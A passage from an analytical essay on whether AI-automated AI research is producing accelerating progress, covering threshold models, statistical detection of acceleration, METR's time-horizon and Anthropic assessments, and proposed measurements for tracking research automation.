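Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. In the model, preparing early shortens the part of a response that has to fit into the remaining time. If people can do nine months of a twelve-month response beforehand, the threshold falls from 5.6 months to 1.4.

Some responses may speed up along with AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that in cybersecurity, attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI systems. If a defence always took one current doubling time to build, there would be time to build it in the model however short the doublings became. Defenders who have to wait for people to approve and install each fix would not have that advantage.

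A fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it removes the singularity. The time left is then no longer a fixed number of doubling times, such as 4.2, and a deadline has to refer to a finite level. In the delayed research equation described earlier, with a three-month delay and the same starting pace, a thousandfold gain takes about 33 months instead of 15.5, or 7.3 starting doubling times instead of 3.4. This ratio also changes over time, because the delay stays at three months while the doublings get shorter. After two years, when the doubling time is down to 2.7 months, another thousandfold gain takes about 16 months, or six current doubling times.

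Leaving chance aside, a response that takes twelve months and must be ready before the first thousandfold gain has to start by month 3.5 without the delay, or by about month 21 with it. The doubling time is 3.5 months at the first deadline and 3.1 months at the second. A wrong guess about the delay would therefore shift a calendar deadline by almost a year and a half, but would barely change a deadline defined by the doubling time.

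## How early acceleration can be told from steady growth

A deadline measured in doubling times is useful only to someone who knows that the doublings will keep getting shorter. If software growth is exponential, a doubling time of 4.5 months this year will still be 4.5 months next year, and a government that mistakes a run of quick results for the start of an explosion will disrupt the industry needlessly. If growth is hyperbolic, a government that waits to be sure will have less time to respond. Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to find out more about how far companies have automated AI research, partly so that they can detect the start of an explosion. How early anyone could detect it depends on how progress arrives and on what the observer can see.

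### A test that favours the observer

Li and colleagues consider an observer with nearly ideal information. As in their model of the singularity's date, improvements of equal size arrive at random times. The average wait between improvements stays constant under steady growth, but under accelerating growth each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by a fixed percentage. The observer starts timing at the right moment, sees every improvement and its date, and knows the initial average wait and how strong any acceleration would be. After a preset number of improvements, the observer decides once whether growth is steady or accelerating.

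Li and colleagues calculate the smallest number of improvements needed to keep the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real acceleration each at 5% or less. The table gives their results for ε = 0.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, with all times in months. The time left is the time between the decision and the singularity if growth really is accelerating. The growth rates in the fourth column follow from ε and the number of improvements.

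| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Growth rate by then, relative to the start | Average time left | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.4–10.8 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.4–6.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 11 | 1.7 | 0.9–2.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 89 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |

If progress comes in 1% improvements, the observer can tell acceleration from steady growth while most of the time to the singularity is still ahead. If it comes in doublings, software is already 512 times as good as at the start by the time the observer can tell, and on average less than two months remain before the singularity.

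In every row, the decision comes too late for a response that takes twelve months. Even with 1% improvements, the doubling time has fallen to 2.7 months by the time of the decision, and the response would have had to start when it was still 3.5 months. Anyone who needs a year to prepare therefore has to begin before the evidence meets the 5% standard.

### Why large steps hide acceleration

The observer's only evidence is the waits between improvements, and a single wait reveals little. In this model, one wait in twenty is shorter than a twentieth of the average, and one in twenty is longer than three times the average. When each improvement is a doubling, acceleration makes each average wait 24% shorter than the last, which is easy to miss when individual waits vary so much.

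An observer can average more waits between improvements when each improvement is small. While software becomes ten times as good, the observer measures about 230 waits if each improvement adds 1%, 24 if each adds 10%, three or four if each is a doubling, and one if each is tenfold. The growth rate rises by a factor of about 2.5 in all four cases.

Late waits also carry much more evidence than early ones. Suppose each improvement adds a proportion h to quality, and write ℓ = ε ln(1 + h) for the amount by which it raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements, the two hypotheses disagree about that logarithm by kℓ, and the evidence from one wait grows roughly as the square of the disagreement. Over n waits the total grows as ℓ²n³, so the number of improvements needed is proportional to $\ell^{-2/3}$. For small steps, Li and colleagues prove that

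$$n\approx(12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3},$$

where z is 1.64 if the observer tolerates errors of 5% and 0.84 for errors of 20%.

Under the formula, an observer who accepts being wrong one time in five could decide after about 83 improvements of 1%, with 12 months left instead of 10. With 10% improvements, about 18 would be enough, leaving about 8.5 months instead of 5.6. If the response is easy to reverse, the extra time is probably worth the higher risk of error.

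Timing smaller improvements lets the observer detect acceleration earlier, but the benefit grows slowly as the improvements shrink. To reach a decision at the 5% standard when the growth rate was only 10% above its starting value, the observer would have to time around 3,600 improvements of about 0.007% each.

### What real observers know

In practice, observers rarely know the starting pace. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that observers who must estimate it from the same record would need about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect acceleration. With 1% improvements, the average time left would then fall from 10 months to about 7.5.

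Real observers also don't know how strong the acceleration would be. Very weak acceleration looks the same as none, so no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every possible acceleration, and observers have to choose the weakest one worth detecting. They would also want to repeat the test as results came in, which gives them many chances to raise a false alarm, and acceleration might begin partway through the record. The numbers in the table don't account for repeated testing or a late start.

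It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and a day later the collection fell to 719 because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this example to distinguish candidate results from results that people have checked, understood and put to use, which are the only ones that could speed up research.

Outsiders mostly see model releases. A test based only on releases can't be better than one based on the full record, but it may be less weak than the bottom rows of the table suggest. If a release contains a hundred small improvements, the wait for it is the sum of a hundred random waits, and its relative scatter is about a tenth of a single wait's. A bigger difficulty is that companies choose release dates for commercial reasons.

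Other information may more than make up for these losses. A company's staff know which teams use the newest model, how much computing power each project gets and what is about to finish training. Li and colleagues' limits do not apply to an observer who knows these things. Such an observer is also better able to tell whether the waits got shorter because of feedback or because of something else, such as a new data centre, which dates alone can't show.

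### Self-amplification that looks like steady progress

The test assumes that growth either has a constant rate or accelerates from the start. In Burtsev's model, the feedback changes in strength as AI develops and can become self-amplifying without an obvious change in the pace of progress.

Burtsev measures capability, x, by the logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, so a straight line in x means exponential growth in what a given budget buys. Progress follows

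$$\frac{dx}{dt}=s\,f(x)\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}.$$

Here s is the baseline research effort, f falls as the remaining problems get harder, and Φ rises as better AI makes researchers more productive, after a delay τ. Let a be the proportional rise in research productivity that a small gain in x could bring, χ the share that survives testing and deployment, and σ the proportional rate at which further progress gets harder. In these symbols, the reproduction number from the discussion of delays is

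$$\mathcal{R}_{AI}=\frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

If a small gain in capability raises research productivity by 3% and makes further progress 2% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5.

To see what the number controls, suppose that one of two identical companies gains a small lead, ξ. Its lead shrinks because it now faces harder problems, and grows because it will have better AI to work with. Burtsev's equation for the lead is

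$$\frac{d\xi}{dt}=v\left[-\sigma\,\xi(t)+\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau)\right],$$

where v is the pace of progress. The pace multiplies both effects, so extra staff or chips can speed up research without changing which effect wins.

Fast progress is therefore possible with a reproduction number below 1. Burtsev sets his baseline so that AI reaches broad human-level competence in 24 years without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. Ten times the research effort would cut that to 2.4 years, still without feedback, while his strongest feedback scenario takes 4.5 years with ordinary effort. Weak feedback can also save a lot of time. In his "smooth scaling" scenario, the reproduction number never reaches 0.2, yet superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of 96.

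Progress can also amplify itself without visibly speeding up, as in his "weak supercritical" scenario, which, like the others, is only an illustration. The reproduction number starts at 0.75 and peaks at about 1.06. Solving the equation with his settings shows that it stays above 1 from a little before year three until late in year eight, well before human-level competence arrives in year 13. During those five years above 1, the pace of progress varies by only about 1% and is 6 or 7% slower than at the start of the scenario.

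In that scenario, a plot of capability over time would be an almost straight line. The feedback keeps progress from slowing down. Without it, the pace would have halved by the time AI reached the capability at which the self-amplifying period ends, and human-level competence would have come 11 years later.

This follows from what the threshold means, not just from the numbers Burtsev chose. Ignoring the delay, the growth rate falls while the reproduction number is below 1 and rises while it is above 1, so the growth rate is momentarily constant at the crossing. The first sign of self-amplification may be that progress has stopped slowing down, which looks like steady exponential growth.

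Measurements inside one company could also miss the point at which the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published ideas and tools. Neither would amplify its improvements on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, three research groups that are each below 1 share their advances freely and go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Closed laboratories that put in more effort take 6.1 years.

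### Forecasting a large jump

A rising growth rate is not enough to tell whether growth is heading for a singularity, because Ord's integral test depends on every level of capability up to infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he therefore counts a growth rate that rises with capability as only limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests also looking at how the strength of the feedback has been changing and how far generation times could fall.

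Ord's argument is sound, but companies and governments mainly need to foresee large finite jumps. Suppose the hyperbola with ε = 0.39 describes software perfectly until month 14, when software is a hundred times as good as at the start. After that, either the hyperbola continues and software becomes infinitely good in less than three months, or the growth rate stays at its month-14 level and software never does. The record up to month 14 is the same in both cases. But the next thousandfold gain takes 2.6 months in the first case and 7.4 in the second, so a response that takes twelve months would be too late in either.

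Small errors in the exponent matter less for predicting a finite jump than for predicting a singularity. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, an ε of 0.05 leads to a singularity after nearly 11 years, while an ε of −0.05 never does. A thousandfold gain takes 38 months in the first case and 54 in the second. Ord warns that behaviour near these borderlines depends on differences too fine for rough measurements of intelligence to reveal. This is a serious problem for predicting a singularity, but a forecast of 38 to 54 months for a thousandfold gain is still useful.

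Forecasts of finite jumps can also fail, since growth could stop just beyond the data. But a forecast of a tenfold gain extends the trend by only 3.3 doublings, while a forecast of a singularity extends it by infinitely many. The forecaster most needs to know how much room for improvement is left.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how an acceleration can be real but brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much that process improves, training as a whole can become at most twice as efficient. An observer who measured only the improving process could correctly detect acceleration but wrongly expect a large jump. Two of the same researchers wrote a note for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) in which they list several such bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any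 of them overwhelming. They conclude that nobody can yet rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Measuring the feedback in advance

Fermi's team used the inverse-count plot to predict the threshold before the pile reached it. They also had time to measure k, because it barely changed unless someone changed the pile. They therefore did not have to wait for the reaction to grow before working out what kind of growth it was.

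AI software is already improving, so to tell early acceleration from steady growth, an observer has to measure how the growth rate changes as the software improves further. This is more like measuring the Chernobyl reactor's void coefficient, which described how the multiplication factor k changed as the cooling water boiled, than measuring k itself.

For a company that had fully automated its research, the research equation suggests a close counterpart to Fermi's plot. Since software growth settles at r/(1 − r) times steady compute growth when r is below 1, dividing compute growth by software growth gives

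$$\frac{g_C}{g_A}=\frac{1}{r}-1,$$

which is 1 at r = 0.5, 0.25 at r = 0.8 and zero at r = 1. If r rose slowly from one model to the next, the company could plot this ratio for successive models and extend the line to zero. It would also face the danger that Fermi noted near the critical point. Software growth would take many months to settle at recent rates of compute growth, and a reading taken too soon could make the threshold look further away than it was.

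While people still do much of the research, the nearest equivalent is a product of three quantities that Cunningham and colleagues use:

- how much extra algorithmic efficiency a given increase in research effort eventually produces;
- how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort;
- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

Each is a ratio of percentage changes, and progress sustains its own acceleration if their product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the product reaches 1 if one more point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made research 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, which puts the product at about 0.6.

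That looks like a reading from a subcritical pile, but a single reading can't show a trend. Cunningham and colleagues think that the 9% has been rising, and that tracking the product and estimating when it will cross 1 is arguably the most important measurement to make. The METR note describes their calibration as very loose and the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

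Their second method shows how uncertain that link is. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, a 1% increase in effective AI labour should raise research effort by 1% multiplied by AI's share of the budget. Older estimates imply that one index point corresponds to roughly 15 to 30% more AI labour. No company publishes AI's share of its budget, but if it were 10%, one point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3%, and the product would be 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.6. The older estimates are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks, so they give no reason to prefer the lower figure, but the gap between the two results means that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the product.

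A randomised trial would be more direct, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for one that measures how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams, leave the others with the previous model, and compare how much useful research each group completed. Repeating the trial with each new model would give a series of results to extrapolate from. The company would also need to measure other things Burtsev lists: how much of the gain reached the next model, how long that took, how much harder further progress had become, and how much other companies benefited.

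The readings would also have to be taken quickly enough to describe current models. At Chernobyl the void coefficient grew as the operators withdrew rods, so a value measured with more rods in the core would have been too low on the night of the accident. Similarly, a three-month trial is informative if a new model arrives every six months, but if several arrive during the trial, the result describes a model the company has already replaced.

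## What AI progress data show about a rising growth rate

No AI company publishes a running record of its software efficiency, the A in the research equations, so outsiders have to judge it from what finished systems can do. Those capabilities can improve faster for reasons other than feedback, so even a clear rise in their growth rate would not show that AI's own contribution to research caused it.

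### The length of the tasks AI can finish

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It runs AI agents on a large set of software, machine-learning and security tasks and, for each model, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the points curve upwards, as they would if the growth rate were rising.

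Part of the bend comes from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line although the models had not changed. METR also had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The pace of growth also varied between models. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 5.7 months on average between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every 3 months from there to GPT-5, and every 6 months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

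Later measurements do not show the doubling time shortening further. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put it at about four months in the spring of 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

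On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 3.6-month figure is third-hand. If it is right, the doubling time is about 110 days, which is longer than January's 89 days and almost the same as the old tasks gave.

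A single speed-up around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth therefore fits the series at least as well as a growth rate that is still rising. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, but its comparison only covers data up to March 2025, which leaves out most of the faster period.

### An infinite horizon without an explosion

Ord points out that a time horizon can shoot up to infinity merely because reliability reaches 100%, so even an infinite time horizon would not show that AI progress had done the same.

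Suppose an AI agent makes a fatal mistake, on average, once in every ten hours' worth of human work, and that mistakes are equally likely at every stage. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is $e^{-ht}$, where h is the error rate, here 0.1 per hour. The 50% horizon is then

$$H=\frac{\ln 2}{h},$$

or 6.9 hours. Now let its developers remove errors at a perfectly steady pace, so that h falls by 0.01 every month. The horizon reaches 13.9 hours after five months, 27.7 after seven and a half, and infinity after ten. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, the same form as the fit to world population, and it contains no feedback whatever.

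Real agents do not fail at a constant rate, and if errors fell by a steady percentage, capability would grow exponentially instead. But the example shows that the shape of a capability curve is weak evidence about the process behind it, because a plot of this agent's error rate would be a straight line.

### A combined benchmark score

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such built-in infinity. Researchers usually treat each additional point as the same proportional gain in capability, so they read a straight line on the index as exponential growth. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In a later analysis with data to September 2026, Epoch found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, the record rose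 from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

The index also sped up once, in 2024, and has since risen at a nearly constant pace. That pace is close to what growth in inputs alone would produce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the index rises 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, so 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues' figures for chips, spending and algorithms multiply to about elevenfold a year. The match is rougher than it looks because estimates of training compute since 2024 are poor, but it leaves little acceleration to explain.

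It is harder to say what happened in 2024. Companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are right. A new training method like this can raise the growth rate for a while even if AI does none of the research. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on the method can increase that amount tenfold within months, but once the method takes up half of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The growth rate therefore rises while the method's share of compute is increasing quickly, and then falls back.

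Reinforcement learning also works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. METR's November update included some tasks that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test next is a large part of research, so progress on a benchmark can accelerate while models hardly improve at this part of the feedback loop.

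### Anthropic's faster year

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives evidence of a second speedup, this one within a single company. A METR team examined Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to compute records, employees and benchmark results for unreleased models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

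The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The drop may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would help explain why the public index, which records the best model from any company, shows no second step.

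Unreleased models also account for some of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi is convinced that progress is accelerating. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks that reading fails once the internal models are included. Until METR published, people outside the company had only the ambiguous data from public models.

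METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the growth rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's additional help would have been about 1.2, and AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Lorica notes that METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, so AI's share has apparently been growing.

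Algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than total growth in effective compute did. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, algorithms supplied 45% of the earlier growth. If the rest continued at its old pace, algorithmic progress had to become three times as fast for total growth to become 1.9 times as fast. With the lower figure of 1.4 for total growth, algorithmic progress had to become 1.9 times as fast.

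The pace of progress can double without continuing to rise. In the research equation with λ and β both equal to 1, suppose research effort and software efficiency both triple every year. If AI doubles research effort once and then stops improving, algorithmic progress at first runs twice as fast. But each gain makes the next one harder to find, so after a year progress is only 20% faster than it was before AI helped. To keep the pace doubled, AI has to keep adding to research effort. The observations at Anthropic cover a single year, which is too short to distinguish a temporary speedup from sustained acceleration without knowing how AI's contribution changed from month to month.

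METR may know something about that which its assessment doesn't include. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists reasons why the figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 may make later growth look fast. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

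### Why compute still matters

METR found that compute growth did not accelerate, which rules out one confound, but the growth itself is another. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, and new algorithms may work only because of that growth. The narrow loop described earlier keeps compute fixed, and nobody has observed a leading AI company under that condition.

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of capability gains that compute doesn't explain. This assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In a 2025 paper that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit varies with scale. They estimate that algorithms for initial training have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. The transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small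 experiments, and 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, and suppose that capability is

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T.$$

With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A doubles capability to 10,000, but doubling A again adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. While T keeps growing, an observer sees better algorithms raise capability year after year. If T stopped growing, even perfect automated researchers could add only a fixed amount. The real relationship is surely milder, but to the extent that it works this way, past data would lead us to overestimate what feedback through software alone can do.

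### What companies report about their own automation

The figures below, all self-reported by the companies, are more directly relevant to the feedback loop because they cover how research is changing as well as what it produces.

| Measure | Change | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
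| Speed-up that Anthropic staff say AI gives them | About 4-fold in April 2026, about 12-fold in October | A staff survey, then informal polls |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8-fold between 2024 and spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on internal coding by AI | 100-fold in six months, to July 2026 | OpenAI |

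Each of these figures rose quickly, but none measures how much faster research went. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If everyone were 12 times as fast at half the work and no faster at the other half, the work as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate for the whole company. METR treats the staff figures as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed-up does not carry over to an organisation.

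Anthropic's Risk Report in August found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI, a more cautious position than the company's automation figures might suggest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public wording that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

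In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. If a threshold requires a more precise measurement than anyone can make, the warning will come late or depend on a choice of wording. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised the company's own analysis.

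OpenAI's data suggest slower change. In September the company said its own measurements showed that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported that a person had still intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that benchmarks are misleading. He compares the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time with extrapolations of METR's chart. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied, and he says the gap is widening every month. He attributes this to benchmark designers needing tasks with a clear pass or fail, which leads them to leave out the messy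 work that fills a researcher's day.

METR's experience supports the explanation. Its agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, and the November tasks that called for judgment showed the same gap. But performance that starts lower can rise just as fast, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons of very different lengths. Naam's argument requires growth itself to be slower on real work, and he has only about four months of data from one company, enough for roughly one doubling on METR's trend. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. His data are a good reason to distrust the forecasts of year-long autonomous work that he criticises, but they can't yet establish a slower trend.

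The METR and OpenAI results may both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Feedback could speed up the narrow capabilities, which are easy to check, while work that needs judgment could still improve slowly.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues put the product of three responses at about 0.6 in September 2026, below the 1 it must exceed for acceleration to sustain itself. They thought the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough.

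Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. Capability rises by 6.5 index points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e. The remaining response is that of research effort to capability, and its 15% threshold is 1/6.5. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, each point raised research productivity by 9%.

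They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true figure is twofold, the product falls to 0.3. But the product could also be higher, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. With the highest estimate, the product would be 1.2, which is above the threshold.

Genewein and colleagues' figures imply that compute grows 3.75-fold a year. If Epoch's index rises 6.5 points for each factor of e in compute or algorithms, a threefold yearly gain in algorithms would raise it by about 16 points a year, and a tenfold gain by about 24. The record score has risen by 14 to 16 points a year, so the public data fit the threefold gain, and a product below 1, better.

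That estimate is an average over the past two years and may already be out of date. The method assumes steady growth, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that it would stop working if feedback made AI progress depart from that. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic's progress is no longer steady. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in compute for internal coding also means that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumed, which would lower the estimated return unless efficiency had sped up to match. An updated calculation would need the growth of research effort and of algorithmic efficiency over the same recent months, which companies have but do not publish.

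### Which measurements would help most

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes 14 metrics that companies and outsiders could track. Several concern human oversight. Others relate to the growth rate, and the table compares those with the three quantities that follow from the feedback loop.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
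|---|---|---|
| Uplift from each successive model | Whether feedback is getting stronger | Self-reports and easy tasks exaggerate it |
| Generation time | How soon one improvement can help produce the next | A short cycle may bring only small gains |
| Research output at fixed compute | Whether better software can sustain progress without more chips | Small experiments may miss gains at large scale |
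| Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | How fast algorithms are improving | The cause could be people, data or AI |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work has passed to AI | Priorities may change for other reasons |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing paid labour | Chip prices and wages also move it |
| Number of researchers | Whether a company still needs people | It may stay high until automation is nearly complete |

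Uplift comes closest to the number missing from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Companies would need to measure it for several models in a row and compare each value with how much capability that model added. Staff surveys are the cheapest source, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that they can miss the largest gains, because researchers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI takes it over completely.

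Measuring research output at fixed compute would address the doubt about scale. A company could give its automated researchers the same compute budget every quarter and measure how much they improved a training method. It would have to repeat the test at several scales because of the difference Gundlach and colleagues found. No company has published such a test.

Ord wants companies to report generation time, the time from one model's improvements to their effect on a successor, because it would show how fast any feedback could compound. According to The Indian Express's report on METR's assessment, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates only hint at the generation time, because models that finish a month or two apart may have been trained in parallel.

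The remaining metrics in the table indicate how far automation has gone more than whether growth will accelerate, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using them together. A rising compute share and a falling number of researchers would together be better evidence of automation than either alone, and a faster fall in the compute needed for a fixed score would show that the automation was having an effect.

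Better data may not settle the argument. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had four different pictures of how automating AI research could go. In the first, AI automates more and more of the research until progress explodes. In the second, AI automates just as much, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going. In the third, the tasks AI can't do hold back progress. In the fourth, research speeds up but people remain central, because they keep finding new tasks that need them.

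People who hold one of these views can usually explain away evidence for another. Someone who expects a plateau sees a weakness in current models as a lasting bottleneck, while someone who expects an explosion sees it as a fault that better tools will soon fix. The November findings fit all four views. Research at one company runs about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, but the models still do badly at work that needs judgment.

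Suppose AI does its share of research instantly, as in the earlier example of a 100-step project. Research can then speed up without limit if AI can eventually do all the work, but only to five times its original speed if a fifth of the work will always need people. In both cases, research runs four times as fast when AI does three-quarters of the work, so speed alone would not distinguish them until shortly before the fivefold limit. A list of the tasks that still needed a person, updated with each new model, could give an earlier indication, because in the second case the same tasks would stay on the list.
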